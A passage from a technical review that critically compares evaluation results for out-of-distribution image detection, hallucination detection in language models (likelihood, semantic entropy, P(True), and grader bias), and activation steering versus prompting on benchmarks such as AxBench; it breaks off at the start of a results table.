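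### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar test sets

ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many everyday things that images without any of them are hard to find. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of the common "unfamiliar" test sets and found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures. Places, for example, has a hayfield class, and hay is an ImageNet class. Only OpenImage-O and a set of plant images were below 5%.

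These errors penalise good detectors. In one image, a vision transformer recognised oranges behind a flying fox and gave them a high probability, which the benchmark counted as a mistake. A weaker network misidentified the image with low confidence and got credit for flagging it. If a share $q$ of the unfamiliar set is really familiar, and a perfect detector cannot tell those images from other familiar ones, its AUROC is

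$$(1 - q) \cdot 1 + q \cdot 0.5 = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

This gives about 79% for SSB-hard, one of the two sets of near images for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. Part of the apparent difficulty in that column therefore comes from the labels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images from Species, which helped Mahalanobis distance more than the baseline, the maximum softmax probability. On a vision transformer, the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones fell by 33.2% for Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6% for the maximum softmax probability. They then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 individually checked images. Even on these cleaner data, many of the eleven detection methods they tested did not consistently outperform the maximum softmax probability across networks.

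### Detecting mistakes of every kind

A hospital mainly needs to know when a classifier's answer is wrong. An unfamiliar class is one possible reason, but blurred images, new subtypes of a known class and ordinary mistakes also matter. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, therefore tested confidence scores on all of these. Their metric ranks the answers by confidence and averages the error rate among the answers kept, over every possible cut-off:

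$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c) \, dc$$

Here $r(c)$ is the error rate among the most confident share $c$ of answers, and lower is better. If three of four answers are right and the wrong one ranks last in confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 6%. If the wrong one ranks third, they are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 15%.

No newer method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of failures. In one test, where a vision transformer sorted subtypes missing from training into broad classes, the average error rate was 10.5% with the maximum softmax probability and 15.9% with Mahalanobis distance. The newer scores did better when the unfamiliar images came from a completely different setting. For a classifier of house-number digits given CIFAR-10 photographs, the rate was 5.3% with the maximum softmax probability and 4.9% with Mahalanobis distance.

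This doesn't contradict the gains on far images in OpenOOD v1.5, because the tasks differ. The image with logits (8, 7, 0) may well be familiar, but the classifier is unsure of its class, so a low confidence score helps catch mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they counted corrupted and restyled photographs of known classes as familiar. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on near images for ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than 10 points.

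Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had weakened the baseline. If the top logit is far above the others, a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds its probability to exactly 1, so all such answers tie in confidence. With 64-bit numbers, the AUROC for catching a vision transformer's mistakes on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.9% to 94.9%. That 9-point gain is larger than many that papers report for new methods.

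### The baseline in 2025 and 2026

The maximum softmax probability is still used both as a detection score and as a baseline. *AOE* (2026) proposes a new way of training on sample unfamiliar images, then uses the maximum softmax probability to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a test on plant diseases, compares every other method against it. Li and colleagues write that such simple approaches tend to give state-of-the-art results. That seems about right for near images but too generous for far ones, given ASH's lead on ImageNet. The benchmarks may also make methods across the field look better than they are. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that the standard scores perform worse when all the training images come from a single domain, such as medical scans.

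Vision-language models have changed the comparison more. CLIP, the best-known, learned to match images with captions, so it can classify an image by comparing it with a list of class names. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP detected far images much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier did, but found no clear difference on near ones. At that time, the only detector designed for CLIP was equivalent to the maximum softmax probability. Later methods such as NegLabel add thousands of words unrelated to the known classes and measure how much of the softmax probability goes to the known class names. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 such words and still includes the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the energy score among its baselines.

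*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its method, without training on ImageNet, can beat the traditional scores even when those use a fine-tuned CLIP. This is a practical gain, but the method uses extra words, which give it information that the traditional scores lack. It beat NegLabel only slightly, with an average AUROC of 95.0% on four test sets compared with 94.8%.

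Two of those sets were Places and Textures. On Places, both methods scored about 93%, although a detector that treated every image with an ImageNet object as familiar would score about 70%. If these are the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled, both methods must usually have flagged images that contain ImageNet objects as unfamiliar. CLIP may respond to the scene as a whole, which some users may prefer. In that case, a higher score on Places is not evidence of better detection in Bitterwolf and colleagues' sense.

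### Do the scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem. The maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy score measure how sure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the activations are. Neither quantity is the probability that an input comes from a different source. That probability also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like:

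$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x) = \frac{\pi q(x)}{\pi q(x) + (1 - \pi) p(x)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. Even a perfect model of the familiar data would give the values 2 and −2 the same density, although 2 is about 7 times as likely among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, and −2 is about 400 times as likely among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones.

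Real classifiers fail in similar ways. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, and its activations for the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Detectors can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based scores separated unfamiliar images from ImageNet photographs that were hard to label because they showed several known classes. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

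Some of Li and colleagues' evidence is weaker. They report that the scores do no better than chance on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues note that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues also train a linear probe on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images, to estimate how well any method could detect unfamiliar images from activations. Even on a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the probe's AUROC stayed below 95%. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so the probe does not set a strict limit. But the best of six standard scores was consistently below the probe, which shows that there is room for improvement.

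The argument means that no score computed from familiar data alone can be best for every kind of unfamiliar input, though a rough score can still catch many far images. Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps mainly when the later ones are similar. In OpenOOD v1.5, outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on such examples, raised AUROC on near images for CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 88.3%, but the examples resembled one of the test sets. Li and colleagues found that the same method lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

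They also tried adding an explicit "unfamiliar" class. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples. It flagged bottles and cans but often failed to flag hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

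## Detecting hallucinations: sequence likelihood and stated confidence

Language models sometimes hallucinate, giving false answers that read as fluently as true ones. A hallucination detector predicts whether an answer is wrong from the model's own signals, such as the probabilities it gave to the words or how much its answers vary when the question is repeated. With a good detector, a system could withhold doubtful answers, warn the user or look the matter up. The detector has to work without the correct answer, which researchers use only to test it.

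Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, on one run and KRAS G12D on the next. Measures of uncertainty are well suited to detecting such errors, but they do little to detect a misconception from the training data, because the model may repeat it every time with high probability.

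### Cheap signals

A language model writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$ one token at a time and computes a probability for each token. The log-likelihood of an answer with $L$ tokens is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Sequence likelihood is roughly the text counterpart of the maximum softmax probability, and it needs no extra model runs because the model computes the token probabilities anyway. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.68 and a log-likelihood of −0.38.

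Each token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to have low likelihoods. The length-normalised form divides the log-likelihood by $L$, which gives −0.13 in the example. (Perplexity, the exponential of the negative of this average, ranks answers identically.) But averaging can hide a doubtful word. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one name with probability 0.3. Its log-likelihood is −1.29, much lower than the first answer's, but its length-normalised value is also −0.13.

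Two other signals come from questioning the model. In P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), the developer shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score. In its simplest form this takes one short extra query, though researchers often add a list of other sampled answers to the prompt. Stated confidence is a simpler method in which the model states how sure it is, in words or as a percentage, so it works even without access to token probabilities.

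### Semantic entropy

A model that hesitates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is unsure only about the wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method first samples several answers to the same question. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, using a second model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. Finally, it adds up the probabilities within each group $c$ and computes the entropy over groups:

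$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

In one of their examples, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

A discrete version, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced for models that hide their token probabilities, uses each group's share of the samples. If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the result is

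$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten differed. The method requires ten extra generations, plus comparisons of meaning, which a much smaller model can do. It can also group answers incorrectly. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service was launched, some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

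Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of models with up to 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was better at predicting whether answers were correct than ordinary entropy, P(True) and a measure of how similar the sampled texts were. They tuned the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, and found that the value used in earlier work would have weakened the entropy baseline. But some of the method's success came from a simple signal, the number of different meanings among ten answers. On trivia questions, this count had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On questions about a supplied passage, the figures were 0.66 and 0.77.

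The 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues covered five question sets and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for the best baseline, P(True). Neither paper's main comparison included the likelihood of a single answer, the signal that takes the least compute.

### The likelihood of one answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, filled this gap. They used greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at each step, and took the negative log-likelihood of the result as the uncertainty score:

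$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Earlier work had used similar scores as rough baselines. Aichberger and colleagues justified the approach theoretically by showing that the probability of the most likely answer follows from the same framework as entropy if predictions are scored on whether the top answer is right, rather than with a logarithmic score. This probability is also easier to estimate than entropy. Greedy decoding often finds an answer close to the most likely one, whereas ten samples give only a rough idea of the entropy over all possible answers.

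They compared the score with five entropy measures, each computed from ten sampled answers, on three question sets and six models (18 settings). The average AUROC was 0.721 for the greedy answer's likelihood and 0.707 for the best entropy measure, the discrete form of semantic entropy. The likelihood did better than every entropy measure in 13 settings, but its lead over the best entropy measure was statistically significant in only five. It trailed in all three settings with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 70B, which is probably the closest of the six models to a modern chatbot.

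For short answers, the result also depended on how the researchers judged correctness. The likelihood's average lead over the best entropy measure in each setting was 0.013 when they counted words shared with a reference answer and 0.005 when they used a language model.

Absolute scores are hard to compare across papers. On full-sentence answers, discrete semantic entropy averaged about 0.61 in this study, far below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy on answers of similar length. The two studies used different models and judges, and their questions only partly overlapped, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

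### Grading by word overlap

Papers on hallucination detection have often graded answers with ROUGE-L. This metric finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $r$, the usual score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{n + r}$$

Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3. If the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or about 0.29, and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, any answer longer than five words counts as wrong.

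Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, graded answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They had people check 200 answers, many chosen because the two graders disagreed. Agreement with the human labels was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The gap would presumably be smaller on randomly chosen answers. The table shows three detectors' scores under each grader, averaged over three question sets. Eigenscore measures how much the model's activations vary across sampled answers.

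| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

Of these three, Eigenscore scores highest on both models with ROUGE-L, and semantic entropy scores highest on both with the judge. Perplexity had the largest fall in any single test, from 0.852 to 0.584, on Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches. This is a 31% drop from the starting score. Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9% because they divide by the lower score.

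These results do not undermine the main findings of Farquhar and colleagues, who graded full-sentence answers with GPT-4. They are a bigger problem for the 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, although that paper reported similar results with exact matching and another word-overlap score.

### How a shared bias creates a gain

Grading errors do not necessarily favour any detector. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what happens if the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share marked wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

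$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every detector's AUROC moves closer to 0.5, the value for random guessing, but the ranking stays the same as long as $a + b$ is above 1.

The order can change if the detector and the grader share a bias. Take 100 answers, half of them short and half long, with 30 correct answers in each half. Length is then useless for detecting errors, and a detector that simply flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose that the grader wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers. It marks 45 answers correct, of which 30 are short, and 55 wrong, of which 35 are long. With half credit for ties, the length detector's measured AUROC is

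$$\frac{30}{45} \cdot \frac{35}{55} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{45} \cdot \frac{20}{55} + \frac{15}{45} \cdot \frac{35}{55}\right) = 0.652$$

A detector whose true AUROC is 0.70 and whose scores do not depend on length has a lower measured AUROC than the useless detector. All 45 answers marked correct are correct, but only 40 of the 55 marked wrong are wrong, so its measured AUROC is $0.5 + 0.2 \times 40/55 = 0.645$. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

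Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they tested eight detection methods with seven graders, on four models and four question sets. Using an answer's length as the score was competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under language-model judges. Those judges agreed most closely with human labels on 450 answers.

The bias can help simple baselines as well as complicated methods. An answer's likelihood falls with its length, so a grader that penalises long answers makes likelihood look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues suggest that this inflated likelihood's ranking in a widely used 2023 benchmark. It may also explain why likelihood's lead in the study by Aichberger and colleagues was larger under word-overlap grading.

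Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which lengthened the answers without adding claims. With ROUGE-L as the grader, AUROC on the Google search questions rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

Length may still carry some real information about whether an answer is wrong, since Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge did the grading. The next table gives AUROC under the judge, averaged over the same question sets, for models that were first given five example answers.

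| Detector | Answers sampled | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Janiak and colleagues write that length can rival or beat semantic entropy. The averages do not quite support this, though average length tied with semantic entropy in one of the six combinations of model and question set and narrowly beat it in another. Their results differ from those of Santilli and colleagues partly because the two studies used different length baselines. Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer, which was also the weakest detector for Llama in Janiak and colleagues' test. But it did better than perplexity on Mistral, so the value of length also seems to depend on the model.

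Language-model judges also make errors. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's measured performance could reach 0.04, larger than many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved that deviation. They also found that a researcher could improve a detector's ranking by picking a convenient grader. The greedy answer's likelihood was among the best three of 14 detectors in 38% of their question-answering tests with averaged judges, and in 69% with the most favourable grader. For length-normalised semantic entropy, the share rose only from 56% to 67%.

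### When to trust stated confidence

If a model says that it is 80% sure, a user needs to know whether about 80% of such answers are correct. A model whose stated confidence passes this test at every level is calibrated:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

AUROC does not measure calibration. A model that states 99% for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but is badly calibrated if many answers are wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which answers to check.

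The likelihood of a free-form answer is usually a poor estimate of the chance that it is correct. In the Paris example, the string "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, while its meaning has a probability of 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues used AUROC instead of calibration measures for this reason. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the options are fixed. Even on these questions, Plaut and colleagues (2024) found that the probabilities of chat models were miscalibrated, although they still helped predict which answers were correct.

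Evidence on P(True) mostly concerns how well it ranks answers, which varies widely. Farquhar and colleagues found that it seemed to improve with model size, and suggested that it could become more competitive for very capable models. They also tested GPT-4 on 150 factual claims, 45 of them false, from biographies it had written. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. But once the most doubtful 20% of claims had been rejected, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

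Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested P(True) on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, from December 2024. P(True)'s AUROC ranged from 0.50 on legal questions to 0.68 on questions that invite common misconceptions. Ielanskyi and colleagues likewise found no task on which P(True) was especially good. These tests measure how well P(True) ranks right answers above wrong ones, so they don't show whether an answer given with 90% stated confidence by a model from 2025 or 2026 has a 90% chance of being right.

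Stated confidence could also share a bias with the judge. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style might affect both, which would be harder to notice than an effect of length. The risk is greater if the same model states the confidence and grades the answers. Santilli and colleagues did not test for such a bias, but a check against human labels would help reveal it.

### Which gains remain at equal cost

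Semantic entropy has a clear advantage over several methods that use the same number of samples. In the 2024 comparison, ordinary entropy reached an AUROC of 0.691 from ten answers, about 0.10 lower than semantic entropy. P(True), whose prompt also included the sampled answers and up to 20 labelled examples, scored 0.09 lower than semantic entropy. Ordinary and semantic entropy start from the same samples, so most of the 0.10 gain should come from grouping answers by meaning. Semantic entropy's margins over simpler uses of ten answers are smaller. It beat counting the meanings by 0.04 to 0.11 in the 2023 paper, and average length by 0.02 to 0.05 in Janiak and colleagues' test.

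It is much less clear that ten extra answers improve on the likelihood of one by enough to justify the extra computation. In the last table, perplexity slightly beat semantic entropy on Llama but trailed it by almost 0.10 on Mistral. Aichberger and colleagues found a small average advantage for likelihood, while Ielanskyi and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, found that length-normalised semantic entropy was among the top three more often on question answering. Likelihood did well on programming problems, where automated tests check the code, so the choice of judge does not matter. Extra computation can also be used to find a more likely answer, but beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step, only slightly improved the likelihood score on trivia questions.

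Linear probes need almost no extra computation once trained, but training them requires labelled answers. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the last layer's activations, with 400 training examples available per question set. Its AUROC was 0.687 on questions like those in training, about 0.10 below semantic entropy, and lower on other question sets. A probe can also pick up the grading bias from its labels. If it is trained on ROUGE-L labels, it can learn to flag long answers, which raises its measured score when ROUGE-L also grades the test answers.

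Hussain and Kantarcioglu got a much better result with SAPLMA, a similar probe from 2023. On HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, its AUROC was 0.91 for Llama-3.3-70B. A method that checks an answer for contradictions with ten further samples reached 0.54, length-normalised likelihood 0.56 and P(True) 0.60. SAPLMA beat the sampling method on all twelve models they tested, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025. They did not run semantic entropy itself on these data, but probes trained to predict it reached at most 0.67.

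However, the size of the advantage is doubtful. The researchers also ran a control that used only the wording of answers, with no access to the model. It scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the paper's main results, but in the text they describe it as no better than chance there. If the 0.77 figure is right, some of the probe's success may come from differences in wording. On HaluEval, an older benchmark that places correct and false answers in the prompt, the control reached 0.98. Another probe, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed themselves, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

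The gain also did not extend to RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents. SAPLMA's AUROC on it was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. In a separate test of transfer, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe scored 0.80 on HaluBench after training on it, but 0.59 after training on the questions about common misconceptions. A probe can therefore be an effective detector that needs little compute if a developer has labelled answers from the same task, but a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will work on another.

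## Steering a model's activations compared with prompting it

Researchers also steer what a model writes by adding a direction $v$, with strength $\alpha$, to its activations. Until early 2025, no large benchmark compared steering methods with prompting.

### Where the directions come from

A standard way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect one set of texts that express a concept and another set that do not, run both through the model, and record the activations at one layer. They then subtract one average from the other:

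$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \; - \; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the activations from the two sets. Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the averages of the two sets were (3, 1) and (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0). Scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). Steering with strength 5 adds (5, 0), which turns an activation of (1, 4) into (6, 4). The program does this for every token at the chosen layer, and the later layers compute the next word from the altered numbers.

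A sparse autoencoder already contains a direction for each of its features, namely the feature's column $w_f$ in the decoder matrix. Steering with the feature means adding $\alpha w_f$ to the activations. Someone first has to find out what each feature does. A variant called clamping sets the feature's activity $z_f$ to a fixed value $c$, decodes, and adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

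$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\, w_f$$

Clamping therefore adds the same direction, but less of it when the feature is already active.

### The AxBench comparison

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared activation steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For every concept, each steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. The study used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it.

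GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, acted as the judge. It rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well the answer incorporated the concept ($c$), how well it related to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

As one rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit, so the harmonic mean approaches zero whatever the other two ratings are. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 has an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from their own use of the benchmark in *Steering LLMs?*. Asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a "China" feature described the sights of Beijing. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an "alcohol"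 feature answered correctly and then added a reminder to drink responsibly. That answer scored 1.5.

A method can therefore average 0.9 by scoring 1.5 on 60% of answers and 0 on the rest. The table shows results for six of the methods.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
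| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE features | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction per concept. LoReFT learns a small transformation of the activations. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it does not change the model's weights, so the results do not show that changing activations works badly in general. The methods that did worst add a single fixed direction to the activations, and increasing its strength always lowered the instruction rating.

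Prompting outperformed the steering methods with less tuning. GPT-4o-mini wrote one prompt per concept, sometimes including examples, and Wu and colleagues used it unchanged. To match the search over steering strengths, they could have had GPT-4o-mini write 14 prompts and kept the one that did best on the same five instructions. Prompting also used none of the 144 labelled responses per concept that were available to the trained methods.

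Two details may partly explain the lowest scores. First, GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that expressed each concept, but the Gemma models wrote the ones that did not, so the difference in means presumably also captured differences between the models' writing styles. Second, the concepts were labels that a language model had written for the SAE features after looking at texts on which they were active. If a label does not describe what happens when the feature is amplified, SAE steering fails, while a prompt that contains the label works just as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

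They tried to correct for this by using the labelled responses to pick the feature that best detected each concept. This improved detection considerably but not steering, which averaged 0.157. They also tried clamping, which averaged 0.088, worse than adding the direction.

### Choosing SAE features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that a feature that detects a concept is often the wrong one for producing it. For example, when they strongly amplified a feature that is active on the word "primary", the model just repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

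Their selection method first multiplies a feature's decoder column by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most directly. They then give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), amplify the feature and look at the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. If it has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the quantity of interest is

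$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without amplification. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability of one of the feature's own words when the feature is amplified. The "hair" feature scored 0.81, and the "primary" feature scored almost 0.

On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 brought SAE steering to about three times the AxBench figures:

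| SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, all features | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The middle row shows that selection explains only part of the gain. It accounts for 0.253 of the 0.355 points at layer 20 (71%), but only 0.083 of the 0.330 points at layer 31 (25%). The rest comes from other differences between the two experiments. Arad and colleagues suggest the choice of test instructions or the instability of judges as causes. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

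They also averaged each rating over the five test answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer first. For example, if one answer has ratings of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another has 0, 2 and 2, AxBench scores both 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score than AxBench's method, so part of the increase is an artefact of the arithmetic.

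The filter also removes concepts, because Arad and colleagues drop any concept whose feature has a low output score instead of looking for a better feature. The scores for prompting and the other rivals still cover all the concepts. In a separate sample of features from every layer, even a threshold ten times lower removed about 60% of the features. The 0.546 therefore estimates how well SAE steering works when the autoencoder has a suitable feature, and a developer with a particular concept in mind may not find one. Even with the filter, SAE steering scored about half as much as prompting, which reached 1.07 on both sets of concepts.

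Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with human ones, the subject tags (such as "baseball") that users give to posts on eleven Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums. For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept up to 50 of the best-matching feature-tag pairs per forum. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

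The comparison with LoRA is not matched, mainly because the concepts differ. One AxBench concept is "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects", which is harder to work into an answer than baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their tags, but prompting also scored much higher on the tags than on the automatic labels, so LoRA would probably have improved too. The tags also came from features selected because they steer well, while AxBench's concepts were not selected to suit LoRA.

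The steering strengths matter less. Wu and colleagues state that they chose a strength separately for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless write that AxBench used one strength for all features, and they present choosing one for each feature as an improvement. The remaining difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen used about 15 answers to choose each strength, compared with AxBench's five, which should help somewhat.

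Their comparison with prompting is much closer to matched, since both methods had the same tags and the same 20 instructions. SAE steering had nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone. It was further behind on the overall score, so most of its remaining disadvantage must come from less fluent or less relevant answers.

The study also contains better evidence that selection matters. A hundred random features with their automatic labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the new set-up alone did not inflate the results. Features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected did better than random ones even with the automatic labels, and removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. AxBench seems to have underestimated what well-chosen SAE features can do, at least on Gemma. The same procedure did not steer Meta's Llama-3.1-8B well.

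### A trained vector that had been trained badly

ReFT-r1, the best of the single-direction methods in AxBench, learns its direction $w$ from responses that express the concept. It first measures how strongly each token's activation points along $w$:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; h_i \cdot w)$$

During training, the method adds $w$, scaled by the average of the $k$ largest $a_i$, to every activation, and adjusts $w$ to make the desired responses more likely. A penalty keeps the other $a_i$ small. The same vector can therefore both detect a concept and make the model express it.

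A simpler alternative is to train a vector only to make the desired responses more likely, without training it for detection. AxBench included this baseline, which had the lowest average score of all, 0.026. Compared with that, ReFT-r1's 0.543 looks like a large gain from learning detection and steering together.

Later in 2025, several of the same researchers trained the plain vector again in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They varied the strength at random during training, where earlier work had fixed it at 1, and searched over 72 combinations of settings. They used the same number of example responses per concept as AxBench. The paper mainly introduces a new training objective, RePS, which the table also includes. Every method in the table except prompting adds a single vector.

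| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
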